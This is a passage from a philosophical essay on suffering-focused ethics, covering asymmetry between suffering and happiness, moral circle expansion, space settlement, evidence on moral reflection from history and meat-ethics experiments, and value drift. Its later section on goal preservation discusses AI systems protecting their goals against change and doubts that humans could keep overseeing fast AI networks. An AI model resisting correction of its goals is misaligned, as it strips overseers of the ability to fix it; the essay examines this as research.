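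More experience might persuade people when argument doesn't. Tomasik suggests that under idealized reflection people could undergo extreme suffering in a controlled way and compare it with other things. He thinks that if reducing suffering really were the most compelling view, others would see this. But he adds that what his own idealized self finds compelling might not convince someone else's.

### The case for weighing happiness and suffering alike

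On the opposing view, good reflection supports equal concern for happiness and suffering, and the Refusers have made a mistake. Ord argues that giving suffering extra weight would make people worse off by their own judgment. People accept some suffering for the sake of happiness, as when they sprint for a bus to avoid missing a play. If everyone wants to accept five units of suffering for ten units of happiness, anyone who counts suffering more than twice as heavily as happiness has to say it would be better to stop them.

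This is persuasive when the same person gets the pain and the reward. In the engineers' project, the million miserable beings get none of the happiness. Ord would add up gains and losses the same way in both cases, but the separateness argument that Ines read applies only to the project.

He also asks what it could mean to say that suffering matters more than happiness. The two have no natural common unit, and if we define the units by moral importance, a unit of suffering matters as much as a unit of happiness by definition. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to give suffering a little extra weight. But it also means that the Weighers can't use symmetry to choose a row of the table. Two people could count happiness and suffering equally and still disagree about whether a miserable life is a hundred or ten thousand times as bad as a happy life is good, so one would build the project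 and the other would reject it. Vinding raises a related objection to the other side, that people who say happiness can outweigh suffering rarely explain in what sense it does, or why.

Many people's intuitions seem to favour the Refusers. In Ursula K. Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a cellar, and some citizens leave when they learn of it. Vinding thinks the story should make us hesitate to say that some people's good lives outweigh others' terrible ones. Mogensen suspects that readers object mainly to the city's use of the child. He imagines instead a child in a distant country whose suffering the city doesn't depend on. If the citizens could relieve that suffering only by destroying their city, he no longer thinks they must do so. His explanation is plausible, and it implies that intuitions about the engineers'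 project might depend on whether the miserable lives are a means to the happy ones or a side effect.

For now, the two sides can agree on a lot in practice. Ord accepts that relieving suffering is often more effective than promoting happiness, and expects nearly all classical utilitarians to agree. The disagreement would matter much more to a civilisation that had already prevented the easily preventable suffering and could create enormous numbers of new happy beings.

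### How a wider moral circle could increase suffering

A person's moral circle is the set of beings whose interests they take into account. *Moral Circle Expansion* (Anthis, 2021) argues that people who want to protect future beings should prioritise widening humanity's circle, ideally until it includes every sentient being. If this succeeded, it would bring people to the second rung of the ladder. *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering* (Vinding, 2018) explains why stopping there could be dangerous.

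Most people who care about wild animals want to preserve their habitats, although the animals in them suffer a great deal. People who care about digital minds may want to create as many happy ones as possible and accept the risk that some will be miserable. Some utilitarians who count animals' interests think it is good to breed animals for meat if their lives contain more happiness than suffering. Before the Weighers changed their minds about outsiders, they would not have created a hen they had no use for, but now they might fill planets with animals for the animals' own sake.

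Vinding calculates how much suffering a seemingly strict standard could permit. Suppose people allow one day of the worst suffering for every ten years of sublime happiness, and settle space with 10³⁰ beings who each live for a hundred years. That makes 10³² years of life. One day in ten years is about one part in 3,650, so the standard permits roughly 2.7 × 10²⁸ years of the worst suffering. Even if people demanded 10¹⁵ times as much happiness in return, they could allow about 27 trillion years of it, nearly two thousand times the age of the universe.

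Vinding sees a low but significant chance that a narrower moral circle would lead to less suffering, but he still expects a wider one to help overall. That seems sensible. Farmed hens exist only because people find them useful, and they suffer largely because people leave them out of the circle, so more concern would help them. Beings that people create out of concern for them are different, because they would not exist without it. Vinding therefore recommends both widening the circle and deepening concern for suffering. If reflection would widen the circle anyway, advocates of early influence should put more of their effort into deepening concern for suffering.

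### Whether settling space would increase suffering

Tomasik thinks that if humans or their descendants settle space, there is about a 70% chance they will cause more suffering than they prevent. He counts only suffering, so a future with vastly more happiness than suffering could still fall within the 70%. He also leaves out any compromise that settlers might make with people who want to reduce suffering.

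He compares each way settlers could reduce suffering with a similar way they could increase it. They could send what Pearce calls "cosmic rescue missions" to help suffering animals on other planets. But nobody has found any such animals, alien life might consist of bacteria or plants, and environmentalists might want to leave it alone. Settlers could also spread animals from Earth, which we know can suffer, and launching small capsules that start life is easier than sending probes to relieve suffering. He expects digital minds to arrive long before anyone could make another planet habitable, so suffering in simulations and computer programs may matter more.

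His more general argument doesn't depend on cruelty or any particular technology. Life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. Settlers who captured more of it could run far more minds than biology supports. So even if they rescued every suffering alien animal they could reach, total suffering would probably rise unless hardly any of the new minds suffered.

How many of them suffer depends partly on which rung of the ladder the settlers have reached. The Refusers would not run minds they expected to be in agony, but the Weighers would if the benefits were large enough. So the 70% is partly a judgement about human values. Tomasik thinks that most people who discovered an immense source of computing power would use it to run more minds, and that suffering-focused values lose out to the human impulse to promote life. Someone who expected reflection to bring the settlers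 to the fourth rung should give a much lower figure.

Human settlers might also keep out crueller aliens. Tomasik tests this idea by supposing that aliens would cause one unit of suffering and compassionate humans half a unit. If there is a 50% chance that something without compassion takes over the human expansion and causes as much suffering as the aliens would, the expected harm is:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

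Human settlement then reduces expected suffering only if the chance that aliens would otherwise arrive is above 75%, which he finds hard to believe. The calculation also assumes that aliens would be less compassionate than humans. If every civilisation converged on the same concern for suffering, there would be no crueller aliens for human settlement to keep out.

### Including every sentient being

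Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on humanity's combined extrapolated volition. The treatment of hens would then depend on how much idealized humans cared about them. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret proposes extrapolating the volitions of all sentient beings instead, and calls this sentientist coherent extrapolated volition.

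The AI would idealize a detailed model of each being's mind and act on the wishes these models shared, without altering the animals' actual brains. Moret admits that nobody knows what an idealized squirrel would want, but thinks that any being that can feel at least wants to be free of bad experiences.

Moret defends the proposal by imagining an AI that follows only the extrapolated volition of the chief executive whose company built it. After enough thought, the executive might care about everyone equally, but other people would be unwise to rely on that. He thinks animals have even less reason to rely on humans, because people care less about animals than about human strangers, as factory farming shows.

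If the AI tried to satisfy every being that would exist after it acted, it could create vast numbers of minds with very simple wishes, and their wishes would outweigh everyone else's. To avoid this, Moret proposes that the AI act at each moment on the volitions of the beings that exist then, and include new ones as soon as they come into existence. He expects this to make it almost impossible for the AI to cause or allow astronomical suffering, because the victims' volitions would immediately count against that suffering.

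That seems too optimistic when happy beings far outnumber the victims. The engineers' project would add a million volitions against the misery and a billion that might favour more projects like it. Moret can reply that the wish to escape agony is probably the strongest any being can have. But if the AI weighted wishes by strength and added them up, each victim's wish would have to be more than a thousand times as strong as each happy being's to outweigh them. So the proposal guarantees that all suffering counts, but not that the worst suffering has priority.

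Yudkowsky objected that animals' volitions might lead to results we would hate, and that including animals would be unfair to people who don't want them included. Moret answers that any violent wishes of predators would meet far stronger opposition from their victims, and that leaving animals out is no fairer, since the AI will affect them too. He is less sure that anyone should try to carry out his plan, because an AI that valued digital minds might create huge numbers of them and fail to notice that they were suffering, or a mistake might lead it to maximise the opposite of what everyone wanted. People who preferred a human-only version might also react in ways that left animals worse off.

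The designers would have to decide for themselves whose volitions to include, because the AI needs to know this before it can start extrapolating. Their choice would make little difference if idealized humans would come to give animals' suffering as much weight as the animals themselves do. Otherwise, it could determine whether the AI gives any weight to suffering that humans are willing to ignore.

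## What history and experiments show about reflection

Designers who wanted to know whether humanity's extrapolated volition would protect hens could look at what ordinary reflection has done so far, since they could not run an idealized one. People have argued about ethics for thousands of years, and more recently researchers have tested what happens when students, philosophers and members of the public think over a moral question. If reflection makes people more concerned about suffering, this history and these experiments should show some sign of it.

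### The spread of liberal values

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that a pull towards moral truth explains much of modern history. He uses "liberalism" to mean a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of each individual and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. Most past societies had very different values. Aristotle approved of wars to capture slaves, and medieval governments could execute people for stealing cabbages. Since 1300 Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year to about 3. Every country has made slavery illegal. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now.

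Huemer argues from this trend to moral realism:

1. Over several centuries, societies all over the world have moved towards liberal values on many separate issues.
2. Natural selection works too slowly to explain this. Americans turned against segregation in the 1960s, and not because racists had started having fewer children.
3. Separate explanations for each change, such as industry making slavery unprofitable, leave it a coincidence that all the changes fit one outlook.
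4. If liberalism is true and people have some ability to recognise moral truths, we should expect a trend like this.

So the trend is evidence that liberalism is true.

In his account of how the process could work, a few people at any time are slightly less biased than their neighbours and see slightly further. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century for tolerating other religions, but not atheism, because that was too far from what his culture accepted. Once Locke's readers had accepted the first step, later reformers could argue for the next one. A civilisation could progress a long way like this in a million years without anyone having exceptional moral insight.

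Some critics doubt the trend itself. Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue, includes the objection that the trend depends on the period you choose. Western countries barely colonised anyone before about 1450 and then spent five hundred years doing it, so an observer in 1750 could have predicted more colonisation. In *Explaining historical moral convergence* (2019), the philosopher Jeroen Hopster also thinks the trend is less robust than Huemer suggests, partly because people who look for it select favourable cases and see history from a Western perspective. But he accepts that there is something to explain. That seems right, since colonisation is only one of Huemer's nine trends, and those in slavery, torture and women's votes would remain without it.

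#### Explaining the trend by self-interest

Nathan Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, explains the trend without appealing to moral truths. His account starts much earlier than Huemer's. In every nomadic foraging society that anthropologists have observed, men refuse to take orders from other men, and everyone gets a share of the meat from large animals. Hierarchies returned with agriculture, which could feed armies, and the new states destroyed or absorbed the foragers around them. So liberal values are partly a return to what most people have always wanted for themselves. Hardly anyone likes being a slave or living in fear of torture, and people resist when they can.

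One group's success also encourages others. In 1780 an enslaved woman called Bett heard someone read out the Massachusetts constitution, which declared that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Cofnas argues that if the white colonists had discovered a moral truth about equality, they should have seen without a lawsuit that it applied to her.

The other cause he gives is empathy. As governments get better at preventing violence, people have less reason to fear each other and become more sensitive to the violence that remains. Cofnas thinks Huemer gives moral beliefs too much credit for the decline in killing. The American murder rate has halved since the 1990s, and nobody thinks this happened because Americans became more opposed to murder. A warrior from the Yanomamö, an Amazonian people with a very high death rate in war, told an anthropologist that they were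 tired of fighting but couldn't trust the other side to stop.

A realist can reply that empathy is one of the ways people detect moral truths. Cofnas answers that evolution gave animals empathy because it helped them look after relatives and partners, so realists need to explain why it would also track moral truth. This objection repeats Street's dilemma and leaves the realist no worse off than before. Cofnas concludes only that the trend doesn't support either side.

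His explanation weakens Huemer's third premise, because self-interest connects the separate changes. Slaves, women and colonised peoples all wanted to stop other people from controlling them. Self-interest works less well as an explanation for people who had nothing to gain, such as the British families who gave up sugar in the 1790s because slaves had grown it. Empathy may explain some of this behaviour. Hopster adds consistency reasoning, in which someone who respects the interests of her own tribe notices that outsiders don't differ from it in any way that matters. Huemer thinks this step requires an intuition of moral truth, while Hopster thinks anti-realists can explain it too.

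Whether the reasoning changed what people did matters more to the question of convergence than whether Huemer or Hopster is right about the source of that insight. If the reasoning did change what people did, reflection has already widened people's concern, whether or not there are moral facts. But Cofnas's account suggests that much of the change came from the victims gaining power. If so, history is weaker evidence about reflection than it appears.

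#### Whether self-interest could itself be moral truth

Marcus Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts Cofnas's explanation but thinks it supports a different kind of realism. On this view, moral truths are truths about what serves people's own ends in the long run. They depend on what people want, so they are not moral truths in the sense Huemer defends. He argues that liberal rules benefit oppressors as well as the oppressed, because oppressed people eventually rebel. In his own theory, he adds that nobody knows which of many possible futures they will face. Breaking norms against murder or theft often ends in disaster for the person who does it, so prudent people learn not to risk it and come to deal fairly with others.

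This view is attractive partly because researchers could test it. Theories of this type differ on how self-interest leads to fairness, and historians could check which account matches how societies changed. But Arvan admits that some kings and slaveholders profit from oppression all their lives. Like other theories that base morality on mutual advantage, this view also gives oppressors no reason to spare victims who can't cause trouble, such as hens.

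### Victims who cannot campaign

We can therefore compare these explanations by looking at animals. If each generation of reformers understands morality a little better than the last, concern should eventually extend to animals, even though they can't demand it. But animals should be left behind if most progress comes from victims asserting their own interests. None of Huemer's nine trends concerns animals.

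People slaughter 200 million chickens a day, or about nine a year for every person alive. Figures in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) imply that the United States alone raises and kills about 8.5 billion land animals a year, 98% of them in factory farms. Many of the countries that gave women the vote and ended segregation also built factory farms, and most of the growth in these numbers came in the past fifty years, when Huemer thinks liberal progress was accelerating.

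This seems to count against the idea that reflection has steadily widened people's concern. But Cofnas points out that people throughout the world have become more concerned about animal welfare, even though animals can't protest. He has to appeal to empathy to explain this change, because self-interest doesn't explain it. So attitudes have improved while the amount of suffering has almost certainly grown.

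A realist could say that the same thing happened with slavery. The number of slaves in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860, while the movement against slavery was also growing, and five years later slavery was illegal. Counting slaves in 1860 would not have predicted this, and the number of farmed animals is a similarly poor measure of where people's values are heading. The comparison is imperfect, however, because slaves escaped, published accounts of their lives and fought in the war that freed them.

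People may also avoid facts that would trouble them. Bastian and colleagues argued in 2012 that meat eaters cope with liking both animals and meat by denying that the animals they eat have much of a mind. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the work in *Revisiting The Motivated Denial Of Mind To Animals Used For Food* and again found support, though weaker than in the original. How much a pig can feel is a factual question, so full information would correct this mistake. Present indifference to farm animals is therefore a less reliable sign of where idealized reflection would end than the size of the meat industry suggests.

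### What a class about meat changes

In history, reflection happens alongside wars, changing wages and new machines, so it is hard to tell what reflection itself changed. An experiment can isolate its effect by giving an argument to some people and not to others. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, did this with 1,143 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. Before the study, Peter Singer, who is famous for his arguments against eating meat, and Bradford Cokelet expected students given the argument to buy less meat. Eric Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because he had earlier found that professors of ethics behave no better than other professors.

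About half of the students read an essay by James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering on factory farms. They then discussed it for 50 minutes. The other students did the same with an essay by Singer about giving to charity. Each group could also watch a related video. The researchers obtained 13,642 campus food receipts from before and after the classes for 495 of the students.

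In their follow-up, published online in 2021, all the students studied the meat essay, and about half also saw an eleven-minute film with footage of factory farms. The researchers had receipts for only 113 of these 730 students, and compared them with receipts from 226 students who weren't taking the courses. The table gives the share of purchases that contained meat, counting only purchases of at least $4.99 to leave out most snacks.

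| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First study, meat essay | 52% | 45% |
| First study, charity essay | 52% | 52% |
| Follow-up, meat essay and film | 51% | 37% |
| Follow-up, meat essay without film | 50% | 47% |
| Follow-up, no class | 52% | 53% |

Schwitzgebel's prediction was wrong. Opinions also changed. In the first study, 43% of those who had read about meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had read about charity. In the follow-up, agreement rose from 37% before the class to 54% after it, and the film had no detectable effect on the increase.

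The studies have some weaknesses. Vegetarians taught every meat class in the first study, though most of the teachers in the follow-up ate meat, and their students' meat purchases fell by a similar amount. With so few receipts, the follow-up had only about a 50% chance of detecting an effect as small as the first study's. The drop from 50% to 47% without the film could easily be chance, although the fall from 30% to 25% across all purchases was barely statistically significant. When the first study's researchers gave students $10 to spend at one restaurant, only 10% of each group chose a meal without meat.

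Most of the students who changed did so only slightly. In the follow-up, meat appeared in 20% of later purchases by students who agreed that eating it is unethical, compared with 26% for the others. The researchers couldn't confidently identify anyone who had become a vegetarian, and they tracked purchases for only weeks or months. Jalil and colleagues (2020) ran a longer study of 215 economics students at Occidental College. Among those who heard a talk on climate and health, meat fell from about 58% to 54% of purchases, but it was nearly back to its old level by the end of the year.

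That talk was about the climate and the students' own health, so even a lasting change might not have reflected concern for animals. The same is true of a British experiment in *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption* (2025), in which 72.7% of participants chose a meat-free meal after a video about the environment, compared with 29.4% in the control group. The effect was much larger than in the Californian studies, but participants chose only one meal. Hens benefit if people stop eating them for any reason, but an advocate who wants future agents to care about suffering needs people to stop because they care about the hens' suffering.

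#### Whether the students reflected their way to agreement

Rachels's essay gives only one side, although the teachers discussed objections. Students who had read an equally good defence of eating meat might have moved the other way. The researchers chose this topic partly because most philosophers who write about it think people should eat less factory-farmed meat, so they expected good reflection to move students that way. The choice was sensible for testing whether classes affect behaviour, but it means the study isn't a neutral test of where reflection leads.

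Classmates may have mattered too. At the end of each follow-up class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day. Overall, 39% did, but the figure ranged from 5% in one class to 79% in another. One teacher reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

In his charity essay, Singer argues that people should give money away instead of spending it on luxuries, yet its readers were less inclined to avoid expensive luxuries than students who had read about meat. The researchers suggest that the readers may have resented the challenge, or may have understood better how much they would have to give up. If so, a moral argument can push people away from its conclusion when acting on it would require a sacrifice.

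Another problem is that the researchers were measuring a change in the average, while convergence means that people end up closer together. Students rated their agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical on a scale from −3 to +3. After the class, the average rose from −0.15 to +0.48, but the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers are spread around the average, only fell from 1.66 to 1.61. The class moved opinion towards concern for animals but left students almost as far apart as before. Many more classes might eventually bring them together near the top of the scale, or the doubtful students might stop changing their minds.

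### Philosophers after years of practice

A single class allows very little reflection, but professional philosophers have spent years at it. David Bourget and David Chalmers asked nearly 1,800 of them for their views in the 2020 PhilPapers survey. About 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 26% towards anti-realism. About 48% thought it permissible in ordinary circumstances to eat both meat and other animal products, while about 27% thought only the other products were permissible and about 18% thought neither was.

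Nearly half of these philosophers object to eating meat, a far larger share than in the general public. Reflection may have caused this, but people who already worry about such questions may also be more likely to become philosophers. The profession is still split almost evenly about a practice that affects tens of billions of animals a year. Philosophers who object don't always change their diet. Schwitzgebel and his co-authors note that philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to call eating meat bad, but report eating it about as often.

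Philosophers' judgements can also depend on things that should make no difference. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, tested this with two puzzles. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone causes it to kill one person instead, for instance by diverting it or by pushing someone into its path. People who consider the pushing case first tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly. In the other puzzle, a disease threatens 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 of them to a gamble that might save everyone, but many switch to the gamble if the safe programme is described as letting 400 die, which means the same thing.

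The order and wording of the cases influenced philosophers at least as much as other academics. The effects were no smaller for participants who had to wait before answering and were encouraged to think about different versions of the case and different ways of describing it. Philosophers with special expertise in these questions did no better. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later experiments have confirmed that order affects philosophers' moral judgements.

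A thinker who made no reasoning errors would be free of the effect of wording, because anyone who sees that saving 200 out of 600 means losing 400 will admit that their answer shouldn't depend on how the choice is described. The effect of order may be harder to correct. Someone who thinks first about pushing a man to his death might decide that diverting the trolley is also a kind of killing, while someone who starts with the diversion might decide that the number of lives saved matters most. Each has used one judgement to assess the other, as Ines did in her two runs, and neither has obviously made a mistake.

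But these experiments took minutes, and each philosopher saw the cases in only one order. With unlimited time, they could try every order and compare their answers. The results make path dependence more believable because expertise didn't remove the influence of order, but we can't infer from them how much of that influence would survive a serious attempt to get rid of it.

### How people weigh suffering against happiness

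The classes and puzzles don't test the last of the five steps, giving suffering enough weight. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2021) came closer in *Population ethical intuitions* by asking members of the public to judge imaginary populations. On average, participants thought it would take more than one happy person to make up for one unhappy person. The published version covers nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total.

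The size of the difference depends on the question. In a pilot study, 172 participants imagined a button that would create a world with ten people who generally suffer and some number who are generally happy. The median participant wanted 1,000 happy people before pushing it, or a hundred for each person who suffers. That would put that participant in the second row of the Weighers' table, among those who would build the engineers' project. The difference was smaller in the main studies. *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, a group that wants more attention to suffering, describes it as weak but still argues that ordinary views support a priority on avoiding futures with large numbers of miserable beings.

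In *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, the independent reviewer Stijn Bruers (2025) praised the research but warned that the framing of such questions can easily influence the answers. He also noted that participants gave suffering extra weight in some of the experiments but not in others, an apparent contradiction. This isn't surprising if most of them had never thought about the subject before. Their answers are probably starting points for reflection more than firm beliefs.

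The researchers also looked at how reflection affects some of these judgements. Participants often cared about the average happiness of a population as well as the total. This sometimes led them to favour adding unhappy people to an even more miserable population, because the newcomers would raise the average. When prompted to reflect rather than go with their first reaction, participants gave more weight to the total. On that view, every additional miserable life makes things worse, which is closer to taking each victim's suffering seriously. But someone who cares about the total can also accept a great deal of misery if there is enough happiness to outweigh it. So reflection moved people away from favouring the addition of unhappy people, which both the Refusers and the Weighers would reject, but it didn't bring them any closer to the Refusers.

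### From a few minutes of thought to idealized reflection

All this evidence comes from people with limited time, incomplete information and ordinary biases. Idealized reflection removes those limits, so some of the findings would no longer hold. A fully informed thinker would not underestimate the minds of pigs, and one who had read the best arguments on every side would not be relying on Rachels alone. The students who called meat unethical and kept buying it are poor evidence of what people would want after perfect reflection, though they are useful evidence of whether people would act on their conclusions.

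It is harder to allow for how much longer future agents could reflect. A 50-minute class moved opinion by 17 percentage points, but we can't extrapolate from that to a million years. If the first class persuades the students who are easiest to persuade, later ones may add very little. The Occidental students drifted back towards their old habits within a year. But a one-term experiment could also miss the kind of weak but steady effect that would matter most in the long run.

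The participants were also all human, so their common starting point could explain any agreement they reached. Lasting disagreement would be more informative, because if people with so much in common stayed divided after hearing the same arguments and correcting their mistakes, it would be hard to believe that every capable mind would agree.

A better experiment would recruit people with opposite views about animals, or about how much happiness could make up for agony. Participants would spend months studying the strongest arguments on both sides, in different orders. Researchers would then measure whether their views had moved closer together and whether the order still mattered. This would still be far from idealized reflection, but it would test directly for convergence, which none of these studies set out to do.

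## What becomes of concern for suffering that was instilled early

A class about meat can change what students buy for a few weeks, but advocates of early influence need changes that last for as long as anyone holds power. Suppose the first civilisation gives 1% of the world's wealth to a trust for protecting machines that can feel, and appoints trustees who sincerely care about suffering. Suppose also that a thousand years later the trust protects no machines.

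The trustees might have studied the evidence, found that the machines feel nothing, and spent the money on animals instead. The founders would have approved if they had known what the trustees knew. Or each generation of trustees might have read the founding deed slightly more loosely than the last, until the trust was paying for concerts. The founders would have hated this, which is value drift. Or the trustees might have kept the founders' values and spent money on machines every year, while rival trusts reinvested everything they earned. Competition would then have selected against concern for suffering without anyone changing their mind, because the trust's share of the world's wealth would have shrunk until it could no longer protect anything.

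### Losing concern through reflection

Founders can't always be so relaxed about changes that come from reflection. Suppose the trustees had followed a long philosophical argument to the conclusion that no suffering matters, endorsing every step. A founder who thinks suffering is objectively bad would call this an error. An anti-realist founder would have to ask whether she would have accepted the argument after the same amount of thought. As with Ines, the answer might depend on what she heard first, so the change could count as endorsed under one reasonable idealizing procedure and as drift under another.

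AI systems may be prone to changes of this kind. Dale and Saad think a system that abandoned its values in response to an evolutionary debunking argument would probably be vulnerable in other ways, perhaps to other philosophical arguments, so debunking arguments make good test cases. A system could pass such a test by finding a flaw in the argument or by ignoring arguments altogether. The founders would not want a trustee that ignored arguments, because it might also ignore evidence about which machines can feel.

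### Whether agents can keep their goals

An agent that cares about suffering has a reason to keep that goal, just as the paperclip maximiser does, but it may not be able to. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, defines "goal preservation" as preventing one's goals from changing, except perhaps where those goals approve of the change. People have tried this with marriage vows, company bylaws and mission statements, but they often fail, partly because, unlike software, they can't copy themselves exactly or restore themselves to an earlier state. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, adds that AI systems needn't age or die, so they would not have to hand power to successors who disagree with them. Error correction could also preserve complicated values far better than books do.

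Tomasik compares stable goals to a hole on a golf course. A ball that rolls around at random for long enough may fall in, and then it stays there unless something knocks it out. Goals might likewise keep changing until some agent acquires the means to keep them stable. This suggests that some goals will eventually last, but not that they will be the ones people instil today.

Tomasik leans towards thinking that it is hard for an AI system to preserve its goals. An advanced system will probably modify itself many times. He quotes Yudkowsky's argument that a system that makes a billion changes without proving them correct is bound to fail if each change carries its own risk of going wrong. If that risk is one in a million, the system should expect about a thousand failures. Tomasik thinks that such proofs would be extremely difficult for systems that learn from data and are hard to interpret,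 and that competition may push AI systems to improve themselves before they have checked the results.

Assadi suggests that a system could also undo its mistakes by going back to an earlier version of itself. That would stop small errors from piling up, but only if the system, or someone in control of it, still wanted to go back. An agent whose concern for suffering had faded would have the same reason to protect its new goals as it once had to protect the old ones. Keeping a human in charge of the big decisions might help for a while, but Tomasik doubts that a human could understand a galaxy-wide network of much faster and better-informed minds well enough to judge what it should do.

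Tomasik also gives a more general reason to expect today's values to disappear. People who extrapolate from a few centuries of growing compassion may be making the mistake a small mammal would have made 50 million years ago if it had noticed its ancestors' tails getting longer and predicted that the trend would continue indefinitely. He thinks it would be very surprising if, out of all the life that has ever existed on Earth, people of this century were the ones whose values lasted for billions of years. This is a fair warning against relying on the trend, but it is weaker evidence that nothing people do now can last, because no earlier species could write its values into machines that copy themselves exactly.

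### Drift in a whole society

A society's goals are harder to keep constant than a single agent's, because they depend on interactions among many agents and no one part contains them. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Tomasik quotes, thinks engineers might build AI systems that keep their values in small, separate parts, backed up and protected from changes elsewhere in the system, and that such systems might drift much less than people do. He still expects some drift, because influence will shift between agents and competition will continue. He doubts that humanity is close to being able to stop this, and calls drift one of the "possibly lamentable facts of life that we cannot change".

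Totalitarian governments have tried to make everyone share the same values, with moderate success that never lasted. Tomasik thinks a digital regime might keep control longer, because it could edit rebellious impulses out of its subjects' code and watch them constantly. Advocates who wanted concern for suffering to last this way would have to hope the regime happened to share it.

Hanson also thinks that too little competition can make drift more harmful. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes his view that a culture stays well adapted only if people's behaviour has enough variety and selection, relative to how fast their surroundings and culture change. But selection removes habits that weaken a society, and indifference to hens doesn't seem to weaken one. So the conditions that Hanson thinks protect a culture from decline might not protect its concern about suffering, and could even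 reduce it.

### Selection by competition

Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. It produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. The writer Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

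Competition could remove concern for suffering in a similar way, and could also affect how much suffering there is. Assadi imagines digital minds that evolve to do their jobs better. They might come to enjoy their work more, or to be more afraid of doing it badly, and nothing guarantees that joy would be more productive than fear. In another of his scenarios, settlers spread through space without coordinating, and those who use resources for anything except making more settlers gradually lose out. A settler who stopped to help a suffering alien animal would be at a disadvantage.

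Modern life may make these pressures look weaker than they will be. A rich country can ban cages for hens and pay a little more for eggs. But Assadi points out that people now live far above subsistence, which may not last if growth has limits and populations keep rising. Technology has also changed so quickly that competition has had little time to select the institutions that do best at each stage. If technology eventually stops improving, small disadvantages will have much longer to take effect.

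Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but have bad long-run effects. States could agree to avoid such practices without a world government, as they did when they limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that people could safely ignore their competitors, like foragers on remote islands before farmers could cross the ocean. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all of these are missing, then, provided civilisation survives, its probability is at least:

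P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance gets a combined probability of 12.5%. To get below 1%, they would have to be nearly 80% confident that each condition will fail, which includes being that confident that defence will have a strong advantage in a world that has failed to coordinate in any other way.

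Convergence would help, because agents who want the same things cooperate more easily. But it would have to happen before competition changes what the most powerful agents value. Otherwise, those agents may later gain the ability to choose the future and use it to pursue their new values.

### Whether concerned agents can keep their share

Concern for suffering can survive competition if the agents who care can hold on to their resources. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, Paul Christiano (2014) argues that the distribution of resources soon after human-level AI arrives may have very long-lasting consequences. In his simple model, whoever controls resources now controls what they produce. Values backed by 1% of the world's resources can then keep that share if their holders invest as much as everyone else.

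Christiano grants that history doesn't look like this. He thinks the main reason is that people are the most important resource, and nobody can control the values of the next generation. Someone with 1% of the world's capital collects only about 0.3% of what the world produces, because workers receive most of it as wages. Governments may tax or confiscate a large fortune, and the managers who take over when its owner dies never share the owner's values exactly.

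Machine intelligence could remove each of these obstacles. An owner could give her machines her values, collect the income from their work, and leave her wealth to a machine that agreed with her about everything. If machines gained political rights, those with her values could also vote to protect her share. The trust for feeling machines might then keep its 1% indefinitely. Christiano finds this plausible but far from certain, and worries that influence could first shift to machines with values alien to ours.

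Tomasik replies that actual shares would still vary a great deal. Some investors choose Google and others choose Pets.com, an online pet shop that soon closed. Wars and revolutions also don't destroy wealth at random, since people with similar values often live in the same places, and rivals may band together against a group because it is becoming too powerful. Christiano accepts that shares would stay constant only in expectation. If the trust had a 10% chance of growing tenfold and a 90% chance of losing everything, its expected share would still be 1%. He also accepts that the model would fail if everyone else cooperated to stamp out a minority's values.

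Even the expected share stays constant only if the agents who care are as patient as the rest. Suppose they own half of the world's wealth, and each period they spend 1% of their wealth on relieving suffering while their rivals reinvest the same fraction of theirs. After 500 periods, they would own less than 1% of the total. They could instead invest everything now and help later. Assadi mentions this strategy, in which groups with costly values compete hard until they are safe from their rivals. But beings who suffered in the meantime would get no help, and if the competition never ended, the help might never come. The group would also have to avoid drift while it waited.

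The effect of early influence depends greatly on whether values only gain and lose power or also change. Tomasik notes that if the competing values stay fixed, giving one more power now should give it more expected power later, however unpredictable the future is. That argument no longer holds if the values mutate and new ones replace most of them within a thousand years.

### Two illustrations of lost influence

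A simple model with invented numbers shows how changes in agents' values can erase early influence. In each period, say a generation, an indifferent agent comes to care about suffering with probability a, and an agent who cares stops caring with probability b. If c is the share of agents who care, then:

next c = c(1 − b) + (1 − c)a

The share of agents who care about suffering approaches a/(a + b), whatever it was at the start. At that level, as many agents gain concern as lose it. Each period multiplies the difference between any two civilisations' shares by 1 − a − b. Christiano seems to have something like this in mind when he writes that human society approaches an equilibrium nearly independent of any single generation's decisions.

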